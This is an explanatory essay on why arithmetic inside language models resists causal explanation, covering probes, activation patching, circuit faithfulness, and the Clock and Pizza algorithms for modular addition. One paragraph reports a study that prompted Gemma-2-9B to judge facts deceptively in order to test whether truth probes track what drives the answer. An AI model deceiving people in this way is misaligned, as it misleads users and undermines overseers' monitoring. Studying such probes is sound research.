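# Why even simple computations inside large language models resist causal explanation

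## What it means to explain how a model adds two numbers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Arithmetic is one of its standard test cases. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and a good one will complete "36 + 59 =" with 95, although nobody programmed an addition routine into it. The task is small and anyone can check the answer, but researchers want to know how the network arrives at it.

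Anyone who downloads an open model can read all its weights, the numbers set by training, and can rerun a sum such as 36 + 59 as often as they like, recording every intermediate value exactly. For a model with 8 billion weights, that record contains about 16 billion operations for each piece of text the model processes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Someone could read the whole record and still not learn why the answer is 95 and not 94, or whether anything similar would happen with 37 + 59.

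Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that we can know everything about a system at its lowest level and still have no obvious way to understand what it does. They tie explanation to compression. The positions of an ideal pendulum over time form an endless list, but an equation and the starting conditions reproduce the whole list. An explanation must also be easier to understand than what it compresses, which a zip file is not. The addition method children learn at school is a good compression because a few lines about columns and carrying replace a table of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Whether the 16 billion operations compress into anything comparable is an open question.

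### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few of their parts come up in every attempt to explain a sum.

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long. The answer, 158, is one token, so the model has to produce it in a single pass through its 32 layers, without writing down any digits or borrows along the way.

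For each token the model keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer then adds something to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is the starting code plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This lets us speak of a single component's contribution. But the contributions add up only in the stream. Later layers transform the sum in ways that are not additive, so the effect of two components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

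The attention output comes from a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the stream at the query's position. A head could therefore carry information about 226 from the first position to the last, where the model must produce its answer.

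The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of neurons, about 14,000 per layer in Llama3-8B. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back into the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. If a neuron's vector raises the logit of "158", the neuron pushes the model towards that answer whenever it fires.

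### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

An obvious way to look for the answer inside the network is to train a linear probe, a much simpler model that predicts a given property from a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for each layer and token position of Llama3-8B to pick the right answer from 1,000 options. The probes were highly accurate only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

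That is a good clue about timing, but strictly it shows only what a probe can extract. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, complained that early work had largely assumed that the model uses the information a probe finds. The model may not use it. For example, a probe might easily read from the stream whether 226 is even just because the code for the token carries that information, while nothing later in the network depends on it. A probe also has thousands of numbers to weigh, so it can pick up accidental correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

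In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a different task to measure how much the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, and took an existing probe for truth. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the residual stream into thousands of features (properties of the input, each with its own direction), they listed the features that the probe weighted most and the features to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. Only 12 of the top 100 features on each list were the same. Removing features on both lists changed between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe's list changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

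The contrast shrinks to 12 against 8.5 per cent when the features are chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, so the probe's own features did have some effect on the answer. Still, the features the probe relied on were a poor guide to what changed the answer, and there is no reason to expect a probe for sums to be a better one.

### Changing one value and watching the answer

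Researchers test whether a model uses an internal value by changing that value. In the basic method, activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's value with the value it takes on another prompt, and see what happens to the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues use the example prompts "226 − 68 =" (answer 158) and "21 + 17 =" (answer 38). The experimenter first runs the model on "21 + 17 =" and stores the values of all components. The experimenter then runs the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaces the value of one component, say the MLP layer in layer 20 at the last position, with its stored value. Everything after that point runs as usual. If the swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component carries something the answer depends on.

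Write P₀ for a probability before the swap and P₁ for the same probability after it. The measure of the effect, which Nikankin and colleagues took over from earlier work, is the average of two relative changes:

E = ½ × [ (P₁(38) − P₀(38)) / P₀(38) + (P₀(158) − P₁(158)) / P₁(158) ]

Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.3. The first term is 0.29 / 0.01 = 29 and the second is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the effect is (29 + 3) / 2 = 16.

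The effect is 16 almost entirely because 38 started with a probability of only 0.01. If it had started at 0.001, the same final state would have given an effect of 151, so the 16 can't be read as a share of anything. The measure is useful for little besides ranking components by their average effect over many prompts.

The choice of the second prompt also matters. "21 + 17 =" differs from "226 − 68 =" in both numbers and in the operator, so a large effect doesn't show which of the three the component carries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, says that the alternative prompt largely defines the task under study.

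Ablation is a cruder intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Mueller and colleagues report the common argument that patching is preferable where possible because it uses a value the component really takes on another prompt, whereas a constant may put the network into a state that never occurs.

Ablation has its own use, which is to test many components at once. After ranking the components, researchers keep the important ones and call them a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that is supposed to carry out the task. Then they ablate everything else and measure how much of the performance survives. The usual yardstick is faithfulness:

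F = (circuit score − empty score) / (full-model score − empty score)

The empty score is the model's score when every component is ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit scores no better than this, and 1 means that it scores as well as the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues scored the model by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token, which gives 1 whenever the model answers correctly. If the empty model scored 0.5 (again an invented figure) and the circuit 0.98, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. The actual circuit they found in Llama3-8B also has a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This means that it recovers 96 per cent of the gap between the empty and full models' scores, not that it gets 96 sums in 100 right.

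Other studies use the same ratio but calculate its inputs differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ablates by running a different prompt instead of taking averages, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers running while it tests a circuit of neurons. These differences make figures from different studies hard to compare, especially since *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in method often shift the score significantly.

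### Four levels of explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the steps inside the model. The ratio above measures behavioural faithfulness. Even a circuit with a perfect score (F = 1) is only a list of parts that suffice for the answer, and does not explain how those parts produce it.

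It helps to separate four questions about how a model adds two numbers. The right-hand column gives a made-up example of the kind of answer each question calls for.

| Level | Question | A possible answer for 226 − 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which components does the result depend on, and at which layers and positions? | The MLP layers in the second half of the network, at the "=" token |
| Representation | What do the values there stand for, and in what form? | The rough size of 226, and separately its last digit |
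| Procedure | What steps lead from these representations to the result? | Subtract the last digits, estimate the size of the difference, combine the two |
| Weights | How do particular weights bring the steps about? | These neurons respond to a last digit of 6 together with one of 8, and their vectors raise every answer that ends in 8 |

The scheme is a variant of one that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Marr held that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and their physical realisation. One of his examples was a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order their items are rung up in, and that such expectations correspond to the axioms of arithmetic and define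 the problem before anyone looks inside the machine.

For a language model that adds, addition is not quite a complete description of the problem at Marr's top level, because training rewards predicting text, and arithmetic matters only as far as it helps with that. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The procedure inside a model may therefore be something other than a clean method for adding, even where its answers are correct.

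The middle level contains two questions, one about representations and one about algorithms, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides it the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that for neural networks we know essentially everything about Marr's bottom level, because it consists of matrix multiplications. That is true of the network as a whole, but it doesn't tell us which of the 8 billion weights produce which step of a procedure, which is the question on the fourth level.

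*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a full understanding needs all of Marr's levels, but that a single study may not be able to cover them all. Research on arithmetic supports this, and the first question about any study of how a model adds is which of the four levels it reaches.

### Locating the sum

The evidence is best at the first level. Much of it goes back to Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan's *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), which they believed was the first attempt to trace arithmetic inside a language model. They studied models with between 2.8 and 7 billion weights, which was small even then. The main one was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion.

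They used activation patching on 1,200 pairs of questions, covering the four basic operations. The questions in each pair differed only in their numbers. For each pair, they copied the output of one whole attention block or MLP layer, at one token, from the run on the first question into the run on the second. Three places stood out in GPT-J: the first MLP layer at the tokens of the two numbers, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last token. The natural reading is that early layers process the numbers at their own tokens, attention carries them to the end of the question, and the late MLP layers turn them into a result.

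But patching alone cannot establish that reading, because the late MLP layers might just be passing the numbers along. To control for this, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Replacing a component's value with the one from the other question will still disturb the calculation if the component carries the numbers, but should have almost no effect if it carries only the result, which is 32 in both runs.

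In GPT-J, the late MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2 per cent of the total effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) when the results differed, but only 4.4 per cent when the results were the same. The pattern in the attention blocks hardly changed. The late MLP layers' share also fell from 43.2 to 5.8 per cent in Pythia 2.8B, from 36.1 to 7.5 per cent in LLaMA 7B, and from 33.5 to 7.4 per cent in Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training in arithmetic.

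They also checked whether these layers simply handle the output of numbers. When GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the question ("Paul has …"), the share was 8.7 per cent, and for factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, it was 4.2 per cent. So the late MLP layers matter much more for calculation than for copying.

A finer test gave a similar result. In layer 19, Stolfo and colleagues patched each of the 4,096 entries of the MLP output separately and picked the 400 with the largest effect. Half of the 400 were the same for sums in digits and sums in words. The overlap with number copying was 22 to 23 per cent, and the overlap with recalling facts was 9 to 10 per cent, as expected by chance.

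The experiment shows a good deal about where the computation happens, at least for these models and for numbers up to 300. It shows a little about representation, since the late MLP layers write something specific to the result. It could not show in what form they write it, or by what steps they get from 25 and 7 to 32. It also did not separate the heads within each attention block. Nikankin and colleagues later found the same flow of information in Llama3-8B, where very few heads matter and each of these copies from a single position. They then studied the neurons and proposed that many small rules produce the answer.

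In April 2026, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann revisited the question with another method in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*. They argued that patching finds modules that can change the answer but is not suited to showing intermediate steps. They used early decoding, also known as the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after each attention block and each MLP layer and feeds it directly into the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. This gives the token that the model would produce if it stopped there.

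The two models were GPT-NeoX-20B, from 2022, and GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Each set had 500 questions of the form "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with no number above 520, so that every number was a single token. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97 per cent of the additions with numbers below 100 and 79 per cent of the larger ones. GPT-2 XL solved 8 per cent of the smaller additions and none of the larger ones.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, number tokens start to gain probability around layer 9, but at that stage they are unrelated to the right answer. For small sums, the right answer appears as early as layer 26 and ranks first from about layer 33. For large sums, it rises between layers 35 and 40 and ranks first only in the last layer. The numbers in the question appear after attention blocks but never rank first after an MLP layer, which fits the division of labour between attention and MLP layers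 that Stolfo and colleagues had described. GPT-2 XL showed no such division, but with only one capable model and one incapable one, it is hard to tell whether the division explains the difference in ability.

In 64 per cent of cases, only one of the two numbers ever became the top prediction at the last position. This is strange because the model mostly gets its sums right, so both numbers must reach that position in some form. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function, with one number openly present as the argument while the other, in a less visible form, gradually turns into the result.

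That may be so, but they inferred it from what early decoding did not show. Early decoding is a readout, like a probe, and it detects only information that is already in the form the output step uses. When they swapped attention outputs between questions that differed only in the operator, the swap at layer 14 cut the probability of the right answer by more than 30 per cent. Yet the plus sign does not reliably appear in the decoded predictions until layer 37. The readout alone would have dated the operator's arrival more than 20 layers too late.

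The same doubt applies to their account of longer sums. GPT-NeoX-20B correctly answered at most 12 per cent of questions with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to missing input, because no more than one of the three numbers became visible in 62 per cent of cases. But if the model can use a number that isn't visible, as it evidently can when there are only two, then a number's not being visible is weak evidence that it is missing. The model must also have failed at least a quarter of the questions even though two or more numbers were visible.

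They acknowledge that further experiments are needed to confirm that the MLP layers rely on the numbers that attention delivers. The two studies, done three years apart with different methods, broadly agree on where the computation happens. How GPT-NeoX-20B represents the number that never appears is still unknown, as are the steps by which it turns 306 and 136 into 442.

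## Modular addition in a small network: the best understood case

For much smaller networks that only add, researchers have written the steps as formulas and checked the formulas against the weights. These networks are the best evidence that we can read a trained network as an algorithm.

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value, the modulus. A clock face works this way with a modulus of 12. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour takes up 30°, so we can also do the sum by adding angles. The 9 is at 270° and the 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. We don't need to check whether the sum has passed 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

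In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its input is three tokens, a, b and "=", and it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 should give 37. The residual stream holds 128 numbers per token, and the layer has four attention heads and 512 neurons. The model has about 227,000 weights, roughly 35,000 times fewer than Llama3-8B.

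The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

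### The Clock algorithm

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds numbers by treating them as angles, and it does this several times in parallel. They called the method Fourier multiplication, but most later work calls it the Clock algorithm.

Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go once around the circle, and with k = 14 they go around it 14 times. The network represents each angle by the two coordinates of a point on the circle:

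a → cos(wa), sin(wa)

b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. That takes products of the coordinates, combined according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the angle of the sum and must compare it with the angle of each possible answer c. A third identity gives the score:

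cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113. This last step is easy to compute because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given answer c, so they can be stored in the output weights.

The products are harder to compute, since most operations in a transformer are additions. But an attention head multiplies its attention weights by the values it moves, and both can depend on the input. In two of the four heads, the attention weight on a was close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, and the values moved were waves of the same frequency. Multiplying the two gives terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The other two heads mainly amplified the original waves.

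In principle, one frequency would be enough. With the lowest, k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but the answers on either side of it score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985. To make the right answer just 100 times as probable as a neighbour, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which the weight decay used in training penalises. At any other single frequency, different wrong answers come equally close. With k = 14, answers that are off by 8 score 0.9985, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn.

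Adding the scores from several frequencies solves the problem. With k = 35, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, so its total from the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 still totals 1.96, and lowering that total requires a third frequency.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

If the network uses a few frequencies, they should be visible in its weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a table of values into waves, to the starting codes of the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

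The weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits were almost as simple. They reduced to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. The coefficients also matched the trigonometric identities. For k = 41, the cosine direction contained 44.8 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 44.8 sin(wa) sin(wb).

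A weighted sum of the five scores cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues used this sum in place of the logits, the loss (a measure of how far the probabilities are from certainty about the right answer) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula did better than the network it was meant to describe, but any correct method of adding would also do better than an imperfect network.

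Ablation is a stricter test because the network still has to compute the answer itself. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. In the neuron activations, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

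Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. In all four, removing these frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all the others improved it.

The formulas also explained why accuracy jumped suddenly during training, though Nanda and colleagues had not built this into them. They measured the loss in earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies left in the logits. This loss began to fall after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before accuracy on new questions rose. So the algorithm formed gradually, and accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the controlled setting in which such measures of hidden progress have worked most completely.

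### The Pizza algorithm

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can arrange its numbers in circles without using the Clock algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, and both learned to add. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, which removed the obvious place to multiply.

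With equal weights, attention can only average the two points:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The result is the midpoint between them, inside the circle. On the clock face, 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°, so their midpoint is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock again. 11 and 3 also add to 2. Their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 30°, and doubling that gives 60° as well. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to the line for any other sum form two opposite slices, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

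The network still has to double the angle, and for this it needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. Its neurons can produce absolute values easily. They use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so that |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score of an answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

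This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. When they lie opposite each other on the circle, the factor is 0. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, even though the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not on another.

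Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the network's codes for the numbers to a single circle. The network with fixed attention was then 32.8 per cent accurate overall, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not vary with a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from each circle in the network with fixed attention, while the Clock formula explained only 75 per cent.

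They also devised two measures for telling the algorithms apart automatically:

| Measure | How it works | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Compares how a logit responds to small changes in the code for a and in the code for b; 1 means identically | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs; near 0 means that the logit depends only on a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |

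Pizza uses only the average of the two points, so it must respond to both in the same way, and low gradient symmetricity rules it out. An algorithm that multiplies the points generally responds differently to each.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines whether a network learns Clock or Pizza. As the share of ordinary attention grew, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share. The researchers argue that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight remains a single number however wide the network is. Some networks seemed to run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

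These results cover only networks that form circles, and most of the networks did not. A strict criterion classed 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers as circular, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study. So even on a task this small, networks trained on the same data can learn at least two known procedures and an unknown number of others that we can't write down.

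### Opening the MLP layer

Neither account explained how the MLP layer computes its output from its input. Nanda and colleagues had described what went into the layer and what came out. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the layer doubles the angle, but only by running it on every possible input. That check amounts to a table of all the inputs and outputs, which doesn't compress anything, so it is not an explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard.

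Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found out how the neurons do it. They studied Pizza networks with fixed attention and a modulus of 59. In their main example, which used four frequencies, almost every neuron worked mainly at one of them. Each neuron also had its own phase φ, a shift that determines the angle at which it fires most strongly. Write s for the half-angle w(a + b)/2. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, a neuron with phase φ has the value

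ReLU(cos(s + φ))

and, for each unit of that value, adds cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit of answer c. The phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side, and this is what doubles the angle. The neuron fires most strongly when s = −φ. Its output is largest for the answer with wc = −2φ, which is 2s, or w(a + b), the angle of the right answer.

A single neuron is a poor guide, though. It fires for half of all angles and favours the same answers every time. But the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, and when many neurons add their outputs, the errors cancel. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over all phases:

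∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

To check this, we can substitute θ = s + φ. The second factor becomes cos(w(c − a − b) + 2θ), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero because it takes opposite values at θ and −θ. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which equals ⅔.

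A real network has around a hundred neurons per frequency. Each acts like one thin rectangle in numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve. In the main example, the estimates were off by 3 to 5 per cent.

Yip and colleagues then asked how much of this they could prove from the weights alone, without running the network on all its inputs. They proved upper bounds on the error of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something, but these are far above 5 per cent. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles, because this spacing lets errors in neighbouring regions cancel in ways that their proof doesn't count.

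They also trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. Of these 100, 78 had an output phase reliably double the input phase at all main frequencies, and 54 had roughly evenly spaced phases. The integration error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies in the 100 networks. The account therefore fits most networks of this type, but not all equally well.

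One result looked wrong at first. These were supposed to be Pizza networks, yet the Clock formula fitted their logits better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86 per cent for Pizza. The cause was a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is positive for the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, just where the Pizza signal fails. Zhong and colleagues had already derived the same expression for what they called accompanying pizzas, but had concluded that these played no significant part in the final predictions. Yip and colleagues showed that this small correction is what makes the logits of a Pizza network look like those of a Clock.

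In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why training produces such a neat arrangement of phases. They studied an even simpler network, with no attention and a modulus of 23, and found the same doubled phases and the same cancellation of errors. They also proved, for a simplified version of the network, that one frequency in each neuron grows exponentially faster than the rest early in training. This is the frequency that starts out strongest, with its input and output phases closest to the doubled relationship. The random starting weights therefore largely determine each neuron's final frequency.

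### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) claims that Clock and Pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem lets us replace a sum modulo 91 with one sum modulo 7 and another modulo 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

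A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so no such lists exist. But a neuron with frequency 14 does something similar. It fires for numbers close together on its circle, where neighbours differ by 8, so it might respond to 40, 48, 56 and 64. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Together, the neurons with one frequency narrow the answer down to one approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that the sets for all the frequencies have in common.

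McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the claim holds, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with a modulus of 113, four frequencies picked at random have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With a modulus ten times larger, six are enough.

They tested this on transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus. In the first layer, simple waves in a and b matched the neurons' inputs very closely, and across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. In the later layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks more often learned frequencies that gave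 exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

I find this more convincing as a description of what the networks have in common than as a replacement for the earlier accounts. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave out how the weights compute the sets, so we cannot tell from the template whether a given network multiplies or averages. MLP networks with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the numbers use every available frequency. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn the codes, cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

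*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, goes further and concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The team examined the inputs to neurons in a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to neurons of one frequency formed a filled disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two dimensions. Averaging produces a filled disc, whereas the Clock should produce only the rim. The team also proved that the rim cannot arise if each neuron treats a and b alike in a certain statistical sense, and found that trained networks nearly always meet this condition.

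Much of the original evidence still holds, because we should expect the five frequencies, the ablation results and the waves in a + b on the output side of the neurons whether attention multiplies the coordinates or the MLP layer doubles an angle. The dispute is over where in the network the angle of the sum first appears. The evidence on that question isn't all on one side, since Nanda and colleagues found multiplication in two attention heads, and the measures of Zhong and colleagues separated the two kinds of network.

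### Why this case was tractable

This network was much easier to analyze because researchers could run all 12,769 questions instead of guessing from samples. A Fourier transform of the full table of results immediately shows that only a few waves matter. The network was trained only on addition, so researchers did not have to consider whether a neuron served some other task, and it had only one layer, so there were few places to look for the computation. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures are specific to small networks on this one task. General-purpose language models have none of these advantages, and researchers disagree about whether they use anything like the Clock algorithm to add.

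Progress was also slow. Researchers reported grokking in 2022, and by the end of that year they had seen the numbers form circles. They described one procedure for the addition in January 2023 and a second in June. It took until December 2024, nearly two years after the first description, to connect the procedure to the weights of the MLP layer, which has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues did this only for networks with fixed attention. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still disputed the first procedure.

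## The view that language models add with one compact algorithm

The last digit of a number returns to 0 after every ten numbers, even though ordinary addition has no modulus and a sum such as 36 + 59 = 95 doesn't wrap around. A language model could therefore use circles for ordinary sums as well, one for the last digit and others for coarser or finer information. If it did so for every sum, a few lines of trigonometry would describe how it adds. There is good evidence for parts of this account, but nobody has shown all of it for a language model.

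### Slow and fast waves in GPT-2

GPT-2 XL, the 2019 model that solved hardly any sums in Baeumel and colleagues' tests, can learn to add with extra training. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on sums of two numbers up to 260. It then solved 99.74 per cent of the sums held back from training. The researchers applied early decoding separately to the output of each attention block and each MLP layer to see which answers each one made more likely.

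For the question "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, some components raised the logits of all numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP layer in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 mainly produced waves with periods of 5 and 10. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

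Slow and fast waves complement each other. A wave with a period of 520 has a broad peak, so it scores 107 and 109 almost as high as 108, but it gives much lower scores to 8 and 208. A wave with a period of 2 rules out 107 and 109 but gives 8 the same score as 108.

To find out whether the model needs both, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones out of the components' outputs. This left the following accuracies:

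| Waves removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention only | From MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The model also made the expected errors. Without slow waves from the MLP layers, it was off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually still got the last digit right. Without fast waves from attention, it was off by less than 6. So in this model the MLP layers mostly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mostly computes remainders.

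The waves come from learning to predict text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it developed no waves, reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy and often made off-by-one errors. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent when trained from scratch. It reached 100 per cent in all five runs when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number codes, kept those fixed and started everything else at random.

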